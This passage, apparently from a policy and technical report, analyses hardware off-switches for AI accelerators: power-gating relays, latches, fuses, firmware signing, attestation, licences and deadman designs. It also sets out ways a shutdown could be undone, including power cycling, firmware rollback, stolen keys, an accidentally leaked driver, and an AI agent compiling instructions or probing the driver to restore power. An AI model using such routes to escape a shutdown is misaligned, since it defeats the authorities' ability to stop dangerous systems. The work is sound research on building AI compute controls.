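*Design and Demonstration of Integrated Micro-electro-mechanical (MEM) Relay Power Gating* (MIT, 2011) describes an early attempt to switch a working chip on and off with relays. The chip drew only 10 to 25 µA. Reliable relays needed hard metals, which make poor contact with each other, so they could carry only about 1 mA per square millimetre of relay area. The MIT group expected smaller relays to carry more than 10 to 100 mA per square millimetre and to fit on top of the chip without enlarging the die. The example chip's 1,250 A, spread over a die the size of Blackwell, comes to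 about 780 mA per square millimetre, about eight times the top of that range.

Later relays have come much closer. *Ultra-Fast, Low-Resistance Nano Gap Electromechanical Switch for Power Gating Applications* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a switch with a gap of only 20 nm between its contacts. It has a resistance of 0.95 Ω, takes 30 ns to operate, and can be made at temperatures low enough to build it on top of a finished chip. About 119,000 of these switches in parallel would bring the resistance down to 8 µΩ. Each would have to carry 10.5 mA and fit into a square 0.12 mm wide. Each switch leaks less than 100 femtoamperes, so the whole array would leak at most about 12 nA, compared with the 25 A estimated earlier that transistor switches might leak.

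Building such an array is much harder than making a single good switch. If some relays opened before others, the last to open would briefly carry far more than their share of the current, which could damage or weld their contacts. *Volatile and non-volatile nano-electromechanical switches fabricated in a CMOS-compatible silicon-on-insulator foundry process* reports relays from a commercial production line at imec, but describes reliable production at very high densities as a big challenge. One type needed 5.6 V to operate, several times the voltage of the logic on an accelerator. Another type can be built to hold its position without power, so an off-switch made from it could stay open even if someone disconnected the chip and later restored its supply.

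Commercial micro-relays are better suited to higher voltages. Menlo Micro (2022) announced one that carries 10 A with a resistance of 10 mΩ, in a package 5 mm square that contains more than 400 switches. Reaching 8 µΩ would take 1,250 packages, which would cover about 20 times the area of a Blackwell GPU. The 125 packages needed just to carry the current would lose 100 mV, or more than 12 per cent of the supply.

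On the 48 V side of the regulators, where the same chip needs only 21 A, three packages would be enough and lose about 0.15 per cent of the voltage. The control voltage, which Power Systems Design's *Can MEMS Technology Revolutionize Power Switching?* gives as 90 V for Menlo's design, is also less of a problem there. In January 2026, Menlo Micro reported that a panel of its relays had switched 500 A at 1,000 V in a test for a future U.S. Navy circuit breaker. For now, a mechanical disconnect is far more practical on the circuit board or in the rack than on the die, although it would also be easier for someone holding the equipment to reach.

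### Whether energy savings would pay for the off-switch

Chipmakers might install power switches to save energy and then, at little extra cost, let an authority use them to turn the chip off. The strength of this dual-use argument depends on which parts of the chip have switches.

Turning off idle parts of a busy chip can clearly save energy. Researchers have proposed schemes similar to Xue and Huang's for smaller devices. *TOM* (2026) describes a language-model accelerator that stores the weights permanently in on-chip memory. Because a language model works through its layers in a fixed order, the chip can power the memory for the current layer, begin waking the next and leave the rest off. However, power gating saves energy only if a section stays idle long enough to make up for the energy used to wake it, as *TRAPTI* (2026) explains for on-chip memory.

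Switches around the whole chip save energy only when the whole chip is idle. Xue and Huang assume that data-centre accelerators are busy 60 per cent of the time, and attribute 17 to 32 per cent of total energy to the idle periods. But the operator can also reduce this waste by turning off the regulator, as happens in Intel's desktop processors, and this adds no resistance while the chip is working.

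Lowering the voltage and clock rate may also recover part of it. *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) measured three types of NVIDIA data-centre GPU that were idle but ready for use. Operators keep models loaded around the clock so that users do not have to wait, and this uses extra power. More than 98 per cent of that extra power came from the software session that a program keeps open on the GPU, and hardly any from the memory the model filled. Vadari concludes that a GPU's power in this condition depends on its voltage and frequency setting, which can change without power switches.

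By a rough calculation, a chipmaker could give up only a little speed in return for lower energy use. Suppose an accelerator costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws 1,000 W while busy, which is 60 per cent of the time, and that electricity costs $0.08 per kWh. Saving 15.5 per cent of the energy it uses while busy would be worth about $330 over its life. Xue and Huang estimate a further saving of $217 per chip on cooling equipment, because peak power falls by 31 W. Together, these savings are about 1.8 per cent of the accelerator's price.

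If a chip that is 1 per cent slower is worth 1 per cent less, these savings would cover the 0.6 to 1 per cent slowdown that a 10 mV drop might cause, but not a loss as large as the 4 to 5 per cent that Intel gained by bypassing its gates. Electricity would have to be several times as expensive, or the accelerator much cheaper, for the energy savings alone to justify the larger loss. The estimate leaves out the value of the die area that the switches occupy.

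The argument works best for the matrix and vector units, which are the parts an off-switch most needs to cut. Their switches take up little area in Xue and Huang's layout, and in many tasks the units are idle often enough for switching them off to save energy. The incentive to add switches is weakest for chips used almost entirely to train large models, because their matrix units are seldom idle. Those chips might therefore have the fewest power switches, although they would most concern an authority worried about dangerous training runs.

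Even where the savings are large enough to justify the switches, a chipmaker could still remove or bypass them when customers preferred speed. Intel did this for its desktop processors, and data-centre accelerators also compete on speed. An authority that wanted to count on the switches would probably have to require them and set a limit on the leakage or remaining voltage when they are open.

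## Waking the chip again, and whether an off-switch should allow it

A power switch that saves energy has to close again as soon as its block has work to do. The same transistors can also serve as an off-switch, but only if a control that doesn't depend on waiting work keeps them open until an authority ends the shutdown.

### How a block wakes

Jeong and colleagues wake their processor core as follows:

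1. The power controller closes a few of the switches, and current begins to recharge the switched rail.
2. When the rail is close to full voltage, the controller closes the remaining switches.
3. A reset signal puts the registers into a known state, since they come back with arbitrary contents.
4. Any retention registers restore the data they saved.
5. The isolation cells release the block's outputs, the clock restarts, and the core spends a few more cycles refilling the registers that kept nothing.

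In an off-switch without retention registers there is no step 4. The block comes back blank, and software has to load its work again.

Closing the switches in stages limits the surge of current into the empty rail. If a rail with capacitance C has to rise by a voltage V in a time t, the average charging current is

I = C × V / t

If the example chip has a capacitance of 1 µF, as assumed earlier, raising its voltage by 0.8 V takes a current of 80 A over 10 ns, or 800 A over 1 ns. The regulator reacts too slowly to supply this charge, so capacitors near the switches have to supply it, and the voltage dips for every circuit that shares them. Jeong and colleagues let the supply voltage of working cores dip by at most 5 per cent and that of sleeping cores by at most 40 per cent, which still leaves enough voltage for retention registers to keep their data. In their simulations, a core woke in 5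 to 14 ns, depending on how many switches closed in the first stage. On an eight-core chip, the 5 ns setting was safe only when the other seven cores were idle. With all seven busy, waking took 13 ns.

*AgileWatts* (Haj Yahya, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes a different way to stagger the closing of the switches, used in Intel's Skylake processors. The switches form a chain in which each one passes the signal to the next, and the last one signals the controller that the whole gate is conducting. Skylake takes 15 ns to close the switches on its vector arithmetic units this way.

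Waking most of an accelerator at once would take longer, mainly because of leakage. As the rail's voltage rises, the block starts to leak again, and by the earlier estimate the example chip leaks 500 A at full voltage. The switches have to supply this on top of the charging current. If the current rose no faster than 2,000 A per microsecond, a rate that may occur in a GPU's ordinary use, it would take 250 ns to reach 500 A. Capacitors on the switched side would add to the delay. Charging 1,200 µF of them at 80 A would take 12 µs.

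### Delays and break-even times

Xue and Huang give the time each part of their simulated chip needs to turn on or off, in clock cycles. They also give each part's break-even time, the shortest idle period for which power gating saves more energy than it uses. The table converts both from cycles to time using the 1,750 MHz clock of their TPU v5p-like chip, where one cycle lasts 0.57 ns.

| Part | On/off delay | Break-even time |
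|---|---|---|
| One cell of a matrix unit | 1 cycle (0.6 ns) | 47 cycles (27 ns) |
| Whole matrix unit | 10 cycles (5.7 ns) | 469 cycles (268 ns) |
| Vector unit | 2 cycles (1.1 ns) | 32 cycles (18 ns) |
| HBM controller and connections | 60 cycles (34 ns) | 412 cycles (235 ns) |
| Chip-to-chip links | 60 cycles (34 ns) | 459 cycles (262 ns) |
| 4 KB of on-chip memory, asleep | 4 cycles (2.3 ns) | 41 cycles (23 ns) |
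| 4 KB of on-chip memory, off | 10 cycles (5.7 ns) | 82 cycles (47 ns) |

Break-even time follows from a simple balance. If turning a block off and on again costs an energy E, the block leaks a power P when idle, and the switches stop a share r of that leakage, then

break-even time = E / (P × r)

For the core that Jeong and colleagues model, waking uses 3.3 nJ. Leakage is 0.355 W and the switches stop 97.7 per cent of it, so the core must stay off for 9.5 ns to save as much energy as waking uses.

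The compiler in Xue and Huang's design turns a vector unit off only if the coming pause is longer than both the break-even time and twice the on/off delay. A wait for data from HBM is always long enough, because the memory takes a few hundred nanoseconds to respond. The matrix units hide most of their wake-up delay by passing the wake-up signal through the grid of cells just ahead of the data, so the calculation waits only for the first cell.

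Break-even time and waking speed matter little for an emergency stop. A one-second shutdown is nearly four million times as long as a matrix unit's break-even time, and an authority facing a dangerous AI system would stop the chip even if doing so wasted energy. How fast the switches restore power is also unimportant when the software takes far longer to restart.

### From a powered circuit to a working model

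A processor core that has lost its state takes much longer to wake than its switches take to close. Haj Yahya and colleagues put the full wake-up of an Intel server core from its deepest sleep at about 30 µs. Closing the switches, steadying the clock generator, resetting the core and reading factory settings from fuses take around 10 µs. Restoring the core's data and internal code takes the other 20 µs.

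With rail gating, the regulator also has to refill the capacitors on the board. The 10 mF assumed earlier would need 8 millicoulombs, which the example chip's full working current would deliver in 6.4 µs. *RTX 5090* (Blackstein, 2025), NVIDIA's slides for a consumer graphics card, advertises core rail gating ten times as fast as before but gives no absolute time. The card turns its cores off between video frames, and the slides work with a deadline of 16 ms per frame, so going off and on again can take a few milliseconds at most.

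A GPU that has lost all power must also restart its firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the steps for NVIDIA GPUs in a mode that protects confidential data. Permanent code in a small security processor first checks that processor's firmware. The driver, software on the host computer, then has the security processor start the processor that manages the GPU, using firmware that normally comes with the driver. NVIDIA says initialising a GPU can add about 1 to 3 seconds to a program's start, because the GPU first clears errors from its memory.

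Restarting the surrounding equipment takes minutes. In NVIDIA's *Rack Reboot Sequence*, the operator waits at least three minutes for capacitors in the power supplies to discharge, two for the management controllers to start and two more for the network switches, then turns on the computers that hold the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, a management controller typically takes up to 3 minutes to start after a power cut, and occasionally 10.

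The model's weights then have to be loaded. Vadari timed this for a model with 7 billion parameters at 29.7 seconds on an H100 GPU, 11.5 on an A100 and 10.8 on an L40S. The H100 sat idle for 22 of those seconds while the host computer prepared the data, and moving the weights into its memory took only about 3. For a model ten times as large, *ShuntServe* (2026) reports an average of 111 seconds to bring a replacement computer into service. Getting the computer ready took 42 seconds, and fetching the weights from remote storage while starting the software took most of the rest.

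Training jobs are slower to restart because they have to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and repeat the work done since. Published times vary widely with the size of the job and the way it stores checkpoints:

- *Leto* (2026) gives 88 seconds for a fast method that combines standby machines with checkpoints held in memory. Repeating lost work accounts for 53 of them.
- *PHOENIX* (2026) gives 150 seconds for an ordinary restart on 64 computers, plus the time to repeat lost work.
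- Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers a production cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, reports an average of 33 minutes to load the checkpoint and data. An abnormal stop also threw away an average of 59 minutes of training, because for most of the run the job saved a checkpoint only every 2.2 hours.
- Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, found that restarting a job of that size at Meta took up to 10 minutes. Re-establishing the connections between GPUs took about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000.

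In such jobs the GPUs work in lockstep, so a mistaken shutdown of one chip normally halts all of them. Salpekar and colleagues reduced the delay to 3 minutes by dividing the GPUs into groups and restarting only the group with the fault. Their jobs already have a failure every 18 minutes at this scale, or 80 a day. If an off-switch tripped by mistake once in ten years on each chip, a job with 100,000 chips would have about 27 extra stops a day, an increase of about a third.

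### What should end the shutdown

After a power gate cuts the supply to a block, it can restore power automatically, on a specific order, or never. A self-waking gate restores it whenever the block has work to do. A latched gate uses a latch, a circuit that holds its state until it receives a particular signal, which here would be a release from the authority. A permanent design uses an electronic fuse, a tiny element in the chip that a current alters irreversibly.

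| Design | Consequence of a false alarm | What an unauthorised restart requires |
|---|---|---|
| Self-waking gate | A delay of nanoseconds to microseconds, if the data survive | Sending the block some work |
| Latch that clears when power is lost | The job stops and has to restart | Disconnecting and reconnecting the power |
| Latch that survives a loss of power | The job stops until the authority releases the chip | Forging the release or getting around the latch |
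| Permanent fuse | The owner has to replace the chip | Getting around the fuse or the switches |

Saving energy this way depends on the chip waking automatically and quickly. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs for a month and found that programs often left them idle for several seconds in the middle of a job. In one such pause, an L40S drew about 110 W, compared with about 35 W after the program had ended. Lowering the clock rate automatically during pauses saved energy but made responses much slower. The researchers report that a modern GPU may need 1 to 500 ms to change its clock rate. Power switches that woke a unit in a few nanoseconds would avoid most of this delay.

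An off-switch, however, has to disable automatic waking. Xue and Huang's design has an "off" setting that overrides it, but software selects this setting with an instruction that can also select "on". Any program allowed to use that instruction could therefore end the shutdown.

The two purposes can still share a set of switches if the enable signal requires both a power request from the energy-saving controller and an "on" output from a latch in the always-on domain. The controller would request power whenever a block had work, as it does now. The latch's output would stay on in ordinary use, so blocks would wake as fast as before. A shutdown order would turn it off, and the controller's requests would then have no effect. This needs very little extra logic, but the wiring must leave software no other way to close the switches.

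### Why the latch should survive a loss of power

A latch made from ordinary logic loses its state when the chip loses all power. If it reset to "permitted" when power came back, anyone could undo the shutdown by unplugging the server for a few minutes.

In a data centre this could happen without anyone meaning to disobey the order, because a chip that has stopped responding looks much like a broken one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a service that detects faulty computers in a cluster of thousands of GPUs and tries to repair them by restarting the software or turning the power off and on. Lablup's cluster retried failed training sessions automatically, typically after 11 minutes. Similar routines could bring back a chip with a volatile latch before the operator had read the order.

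One remedy is for the latch to start as "forbidden" every time the chip powers on, much like a licence allowance that resets to zero. The authority would then have to approve every restart, including ordinary ones after maintenance or a power failure. Alternatively, the chip could record the shutdown in memory that needs no power, and the switches would stay open at start-up until the controller had read that record. Lawful restarts would then need no approval. GPUs already store some settings in a similar way. NVIDIA's *Data Persistence* explains that a GPU loses its clock settings and software power limit when the driver shuts it down, but keeps its error-correction mode on the board across restarts until the user changes it. An off-switch would need a record that persists in the same way but that the user cannot change.

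### When a permanent shutdown makes sense

Fuses also keep their setting without power, and they have no release signal to protect. But a fuse of this kind only stores a setting. The power controller still has to read it and keep the switches open, so the fuse is no stronger than the circuits that act on it.

Permanence also makes mistakes expensive. Lablup's training job used 480 GPUs at a time, and an abnormal stop lost about an hour and a half, or 730 GPU-hours. If a GPU costs $30,000 and lasts five years, as assumed earlier, that time was worth about $0.68 per GPU-hour, or roughly $500 in total. Blowing the fuses on the same 480 chips by mistake would destroy $14.4 million of hardware. The owner would also have to install and test the replacements, and the Beam cluster tests every repaired or newly added computer for 2 to 2.5 hours.

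The cost of a mistake affects how soon an authority can reasonably act. Suppose it believes with probability p that a danger is real, that stopping the chips would prevent harm worth H, and that the shutdown itself costs C. Stopping the chips is worthwhile if

p × H > C

Suppose 10,000 chips might cause $1 billion of harm. Latching them off for a day costs about $160,000 in hardware time, so it is worthwhile if the probability of that harm exceeds 0.016 per cent. Destroying them with fuses costs $300 million, which raises the threshold to 30 per cent. The $160,000 estimate is too low for chips that run essential services, since an hour of their work can be worth far more than an hour of hardware time. Even so, the gap between the thresholds is large enough that an authority with only a latch could act on early, uncertain warnings, while one with only fuses would have to wait for strong evidence.

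A permanent shutdown is easier to justify for stolen or smuggled chips, which the authority never intends to turn back on. A chipmaker could provide a latch for emergencies and a fuse for these cases, each with its own command. The fuse command would need stronger protection, because an intruder could use it to destroy the hardware in a whole data centre but could only cause an outage with the latch command.

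## Who controls the switch: firmware, power controllers and trust

A power switch conducts or blocks according to the voltage on its enable signal, regardless of who set that voltage. A shutdown therefore lasts only as long as only the authority can change the signal. On an ordinary accelerator, several layers of software and hardware can affect the signal, and the chip's user or owner controls most of them.

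### From the application to the manufacturer

The table follows the chain of control from the program that uses the chip to the company that made it. Operators manage a server remotely through its board management controller, a small separate computer inside the server.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | How it could undo a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The chip's user | Sending work to a block that wakes automatically |
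| Compiler | The chip's user | Inserting instructions that turn blocks on |
| Driver | The owner of the host computer | Changing power settings or loading different firmware |
| Power-controller firmware | The manufacturer, which writes it | Closing the switches directly |
| Board management controller | The owner of the server | Turning the power off and on, which clears an ordinary latch |
| Firmware release process | The manufacturer | Issuing new firmware that ignores the shutdown |

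Xue and Huang's proposed design gives the compiler a good deal of control. Software can override the hardware's power decisions with an instruction called "setpm", for "set power mode". One instruction can set several units at once, and a program can determine which units to set while it is running. Whoever runs the compiler can also change the break-even times it uses.

This makes sense for saving energy, because a wrong setting only wastes some electricity or time. An off-switch would need the latch described earlier, because setpm is in the same instruction stream as the arithmetic and anyone who can write a program for the chip can include it. While the latch held the switches open, a program would get stuck at the first instruction that needed an unpowered unit, because the processor issues instructions in a fixed order and holds back any whose unit has no power.

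An AI model running on the chip cannot issue a setpm instruction just by producing text, because its weights are data and the compiled program determines which instructions the chip runs. The risk is greater if the model is an agent that writes and runs its own code, since it could compile a program containing the instruction or look for flaws in the driver.

In its Nehalem processors, Intel moved control of the power gates from ordinary programs to a power control unit. PC Perspective's *Inside the Nehalem* describes a unit with more than a million transistors, more than Intel's entire 386 processor had. It reads temperature, current and power sensors and sets the power state of each core. An application can influence it only indirectly, by keeping a core busy or leaving it idle. But the unit runs firmware that Intel could update throughout the processor's life, so anyone able to install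 their own firmware could change how the unit used the power gates.

### What secure boot and attestation prove

Manufacturers protect firmware by digitally signing each release with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip holds the matching public key, which lets it check signatures but not create them. In secure boot, the chip checks the firmware's signature every time it starts and refuses to run firmware that fails.

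A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved this exact firmware. The firmware may still have bugs, or the manufacturer may not have meant to release it. An intruder who finds a bug may be able to take over approved firmware after the chip has started.

Old firmware keeps its valid signature, so secure boot alone would let an owner go back to a version without the off-switch. Rollback protection prevents this by storing the lowest version number the chip will accept, in memory where the number can only rise. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that the chip will still accept a flawed version if its number is at or above that minimum. For example, if the minimum is version 5 and version 8 fixes a bug in version 7 that disables the off-switch, the chip will accept version 7 until something raises the minimum to 8. An owner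 who wants the off-switch disabled has no reason to install the update that raises it.

Remote attestation gives an outsider evidence of what a chip is running. The chip compiles a report of information such as its firmware version and signs it with its own private key. The outsider usually sends a random number for the chip to include, so the owner cannot pass off an old report as a new one. Petrie suggests including the stored minimum firmware version in the report, so the regulator could see whether the chip could still go back to faulty firmware.

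An attestation report proves that a device with a particular key reported a particular state. If someone extracts the key, they can produce such reports on any computer. Also, a report that the firmware has ordered a shutdown does not prove that the switches opened. To prove that, the report would need to include a voltage reading from the switched rail, taken by a sensor whose readings the firmware could not falsify.

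### What NVIDIA's data-centre chips offer

NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, a data-centre GPU, describes most of the features needed to protect firmware. According to the passage Petrie quotes, a component called the CEC checks the GPU's stored firmware before letting the GPU start. It also provides rollback protection and key revocation, which lets a manufacturer withdraw a signing key that is no longer safe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds, citing a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, that NVIDIA fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture and that the GPU can produce attestation reports, which a protected part of the host's processor verifies.

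These features establish which firmware a GPU is running, but they do not let an outside authority control the power switches. For that, NVIDIA would have to write a shutdown command into the firmware and decide whose signature the firmware should accept.

NVIDIA also designed its confidential computing features for a different threat. They are meant to stop data centre operators from seeing the data of customers who rent their GPUs. With an off-switch, the attacker may be the customer. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain that most work on chip security has aimed to protect users, whereas rules enforced by the chip have to withstand attacks by users. They leave open how well existing secure boot would protect a licensing system.

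Breaches of similar protections on ordinary processors are a reason for caution. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists repeated breaches of Intel's SGX, which creates protected areas for confidential programs. In one of them, Plundervolt, attackers used a software setting to lower the processor's voltage, which caused errors in calculations inside the protected area. A power controller that accepts voltage settings from the driver could likewise endanger the security circuits that share its supply.

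### Licensing in firmware

A licence in this context is a signed permission that lets a chip work for a limited time or number of operations. Petrie designed a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. After secure boot, it works as follows:

1. The firmware looks for an unused licence in the chip's memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence used before, grants a reasonable allowance and carries the regulator's signature.
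3. It records the licence as used and adds the allowance, which is a number of clock cycles.
4. It subtracts cycles as the chip works. When none are left, it halts the chip until a new licence arrives.

A firmware off-switch could be ready sooner than any other off-switch in the chip because it reuses security features many accelerators already have. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. A manufacturer could then have the firmware on new and previously sold chips within a year, while a hardware version would take two to four years.

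The firmware must record used licences where the owner cannot erase the record, but the most secure place, a set of fuses on the chip, may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which the modelled TPU-like chip would use in 6.6 days of continuous work at 1,750 MHz. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years. Larger licences would make the bits last longer, but would also let a chip run for longer after the regulator had decided to stop it. Alternatively, the chip could generate a request containing random data each time it starts and accept only a licence issued in response to that request. It would need no permanent record, but every restart would need the regulator's approval.

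Petrie does not specify how the firmware should halt the chip. It could change the power switches' enable signal when the allowance runs out. The RAND report proposes a milder penalty, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: a GPU whose licence has expired falls back to 1 per cent of its performance, so 10,000 unlicensed chips would have about the computing power of 100 licensed ones. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock features of a processor they already own. Intel's product shows that commercial chips can enforce licences, although its paying customers have much less reason to break the system than someone with a large stock of smuggled accelerators.

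All chips of one model normally run the same firmware, so a single failure could free every one of them:

- **The manufacturer's signing key.** The regulator's public key is part of the firmware. Anyone who can sign firmware can therefore replace that key with their own or leave out the licence check. They could also sign an update that shuts down chips in lawful use. An employee might do this without stealing the key, by slipping the change into an official release.
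- **The regulator's signing key.** Whoever obtains it can issue unlimited licences without touching the firmware.
- **A flawed release.** Chips can go on using it until their stored minimum version rises.
- **The meter and the halt.** Some programs might avoid the checks that compare the chip's use with its allowance, or an attacker might disable the halting mechanism itself.

The meter may be a particular problem if a manufacturer relies on existing counters, such as those in H100s that count arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes these counters as the weakest basis for enforcement against a determined opponent, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

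*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that firmware measures will not be perfectly secure and recommends them as a supplement to export controls. A system that disabled most smuggled chips could still support those controls by making smuggling less profitable, but it would be a poor emergency stop if it missed the dangerous chips. Petrie's later design moves the checks into circuits because firmware has single points of failure.

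### How NVIDIA removed its own mining limiter

In February 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by performing large numbers of calculations. That month, NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver for one card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect mining of the currency Ethereum and halve the mining speed.

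NVIDIA was confident that users could not remove its cryptocurrency mining limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reported that the company described a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Going back to an older driver would not remove the limit, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*.

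The following month, NVIDIA released a test version of a newer driver that removed the limit in some configurations. The company told TechRadar that the driver had "inadvertently included" code for internal development (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). It withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Installing one of those copies was enough to remove the limit in those configurations.

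Users did not have to break any cryptography. The driver would have passed a signature check because it came from NVIDIA. Rollback protection would not have blocked the driver, since it was newer than the version with the limit. Attestation could have revealed which cards were running it, but only if somebody had been collecting the reports and could act on them.

An accelerator's off-switch might be more reliable than the mining limiter. The limiter had to recognise one type of calculation among many, and Petrie expected firmware that counts clock cycles to be simpler to build because it does not have to do this. A manufacturer could also sign its development versions with a separate key that chips on sale do not accept. NVIDIA may have checked its faulty release less strictly than it would check firmware for a national off-switch, because the mistake affected graphics cards and had mainly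 commercial consequences. Even so, any off-switch in updatable firmware depends on the manufacturer making no such mistake in any release that the chips will accept.

### A controller without updatable firmware

A designer could build the circuit that controls the off-switch's latch so that nobody can change it after manufacture. The chip's ordinary power controller would still run updatable firmware and save energy. The fixed circuit would only check signed shutdown and release orders, set the latch and store its state. A faulty or malicious firmware update could not then alter the rule that keeps the switches open.

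Petrie estimates that a circuit that checks a signature and controls a piece of essential logic would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, less than 4% of the number in Nehalem's power control unit. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so several of these circuits would take up a negligible share of it. A small circuit with one function is also easier to test thoroughly, and engineers may be able to prove mathematically that it meets its specification.

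The circuit's main drawback is that nobody can patch it. If a bug let people forge release orders, every chip with the circuit would lack a secure off-switch for the rest of its working life, perhaps five years, and new hardware takes years to design and manufacture. If a bug made the circuit reject genuine release orders, a shutdown would be permanent. If the logic were in updatable firmware instead, a patch could fix either bug much sooner, provided that owners installed it.

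Petrie would build the public key for checking release orders into the chip's wiring so that nobody could change it. But the authority then could not replace it if someone stole the matching private key. He suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from one theft. The signature method could also become unsafe, for example if quantum computers become able to break it. As a precaution, a chip could contain several circuits that use different methods and require all of them to accept a release order, but a fault in any one circuit could then keep a lawful chip off.

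Test modes could bypass the latch. Chipmakers need them to find faulty chips, but before sale they would have to permanently disable any mode that could close the switches directly.

### A separate security processor

A second option is to give the off-switch its own small security processor, with a connection to the latch that the main firmware cannot use. This processor would still run firmware, so the manufacturer could correct mistakes. That firmware would do much less than the software that runs a GPU and would not come from the driver, so an intruder would have fewer ways in.

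Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a more ambitious processor of this kind. It would sit between the accelerator and everything else, inside a tamper-detecting enclosure, and could check how much computation went into training a model. It could enforce rules by blocking communication or limiting the accelerator's power. They note that many Intel processors already include a separate controller, the Intel Management Engine, for functions such as theft prevention and feature licensing. But its design is secret, and they want an open one that outsiders can inspect for backdoors (hidden ways around the security).

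Checking all of an accelerator's traffic could require a lot of computation. Petrie and colleagues estimate that, without dedicated circuits, encrypting everything an H100 sends to other GPUs would take about 3 per cent of its computing power. A processor that only controlled an off-switch could avoid this overhead because it would not need to inspect the traffic. It would still need protected memory for its keys and the latch's state, and a power supply that stayed on when the main switches opened.

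The security processor could be a separate chip or part of the accelerator. A separate chip is easier for outsiders to inspect, and several types of accelerator could use the same one. But someone might intercept accelerators before the manufacturer attaches it. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two cryptographically, so that the accelerator will not work without its own security processor. In an off-switch, the latch should therefore accept only signed messages, since an attacker could imitate a plain electrical signal between two chips. A processor on the same die avoids the exposed connection, but outsiders would have to trust or examine part of a proprietary design.

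A single security processor is also a single point of failure. Petrie and colleagues consider using three, from different manufacturers, and requiring two to agree on any action, so that one compromised processor could not release the chip by itself. In their design, all three would run the same instructions, so a bug in that code would affect them all. Separately written firmware would reduce this risk but would require developing and testing three versions. Petrie and colleagues also warn that more processors could mean more opportunities for sabotage, since one compromised processor might be enough to disrupt the chip's lawful use.

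A firmware fix works only if chip owners install it. Petrie and colleagues suggest regular licences that specify a minimum firmware version, so that a chip with older firmware stops working. With three-month licences, an owner can delay an important fix for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce the delay but make more work for operators.

They also propose letting owners always return to a permanently approved version with only basic restrictions, as a safeguard against authorities that gradually impose harsher rules. In a chip with an off-switch, that version would have to enforce the latch, or an owner could end a shutdown by reverting.

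### Requiring several signatures

The third remedy is to have the chip require signatures from at least k of n authorised parties before it accepts a firmware update or a release order. An attacker then needs k keys to forge an approval, but nobody can issue a genuine one if n − k + 1 of the parties refuse to sign or lose their keys.

The table assumes that each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen over the life of the chips and a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when needed, and that these events are independent.

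| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can forge approval | Chance that genuine approval is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of five signatures reduces both the risk of forgery and the risk of the chips being wrongly kept off by a factor of about 40. Requiring all five makes forgery extremely unlikely but lets any one party keep the chips off. The improvement would be smaller if the parties shared a weakness, such as the same brand of key-storage equipment. It would disappear if one company prepared the firmware and the others signed it without checking, because all five could then approve the same mistake.

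Collecting signatures from several parties also takes longer, which matters most when an update has to fix a dangerous bug quickly. Petrie and colleagues list recovery from a bad update as an unsolved problem. Losing keys could be worse, because if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys needed for licences, chips that depended on them would stop permanently. Petrie therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places. Since the parties may change, Petrie and colleagues would let each approved update revise the list of signatories, but a group with enough votes could use this to remove the others.

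A related proposal would require several parties to sign before a large training run can begin. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of this and lists unanswered questions about who would choose the signatories, how they would manage their keys and what should happen if one did not respond. An off-switch would raise the same questions, and there would be less time to settle them in an emergency.

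A chipmaker could combine the remedies by building a small fixed circuit that checks several signatures and leaving everything else to ordinary firmware. The firmware could carry messages to the circuit without being able to forge them. But it could still fail to deliver them, and so could the owner of a chip with no network connection. If a shutdown order is lost, the chip keeps running, whereas losing a release order only prolongs a shutdown. A deadman design avoids this problem because it stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving.

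## Renewable licences, and whether to cut supply, logic or speed

An "off" command works only if it reaches the chip, and the chip's owner controls every route to it. Someone with smuggled accelerators can unplug the network cable, keep the servers in a room with metal walls, or filter out the authority's messages. In his 2025 paper on embedded off-switches, Petrie concludes that nobody can reliably send such a command to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown location.

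In a deadman design, a chip turns off unless it keeps receiving licences, so the authority can stop it by issuing no more. The name comes from a handle in train cabs that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. An owner who blocks the authority's messages also blocks the licences, so the chip still stops. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this design the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the design also suits air-gapped data centres, which have no link to outside networks. Staff can carry the licences in on a storage device.

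The drawback is that a lost or late message stops lawful chips too.

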